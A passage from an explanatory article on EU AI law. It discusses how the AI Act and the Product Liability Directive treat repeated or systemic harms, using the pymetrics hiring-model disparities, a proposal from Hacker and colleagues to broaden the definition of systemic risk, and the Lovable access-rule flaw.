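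Once the high-risk rules apply to a system, they take account of repetition. Its provider must report a "widespread infringement" within two days, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents. The term covers cases such as one company's unlawful practice harming people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. This could help reveal a flaw that affects many employers, but only if the provider checks each position separately. Racial disparities at some of pymetrics' clients were not visible in an average across all of them.

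EU equality law already forbids employers to discriminate, and data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone. But an applicant rejected by every employer that uses the model can't claim under the Product Liability Directive for the lost income or the discrimination itself.

### Four levels of risk and the case for a narrow definition

Hacker and colleagues want a definition that could include such a model. They distinguish four levels: a single widely used model, several similar models, a model combined with a platform, and a model built into an institution's decisions. Their example of the last is a system that predicts crime from biased police records and may keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

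These levels help an investigator decide where to look, but they do not measure how serious a risk is. A flaw in a hiring model could still turn out to be an ordinary defect, even if the model is widely used and built into employers' decisions.

The researchers propose removing the references to the most advanced models and to the Union market. They argue that discrimination and false information can damage society even when their economic effects are hard to measure. Their proposal would also require regulators to consider collective harms explicitly and assess AI and platforms together.

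There are good reasons for a narrow definition of systemic risk. A company needs to know before release whether it has extra duties, and it can estimate its computing use far more easily than its effect on society. Under a broader definition, a small firm might have to spend much of its budget on assessments designed for OpenAI or Google. Regulators also have limited staff, and the developer of a widely used model can correct faults that its business customers can't.

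Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may limit the strictest duties by computing power, test results or company size. But they object that the Act builds these limits into its definition of systemic risk, which implies that less advanced models cannot pose such risks. Separating the definition from the limits would make the law more accurate without adding duties for every small developer.

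The present rules do not always place duties on whoever is best able to act. When Lovable built applications without proper access rules, the company was best placed to prevent the mistake in new ones. But its tool falls outside the rules for hiring systems and for the most advanced models, and a leak of personal data is not by itself damage under the Product Liability Directive. Data protection law places duties on the owner of each application, who may be unable to recognise the flaw. Requiring toolmakers to scan for known flaws and warn their customers would address this without changing the definition of systemic risk. For hiring models, ending the exception for older designs would probably achieve more than broadening the definition.
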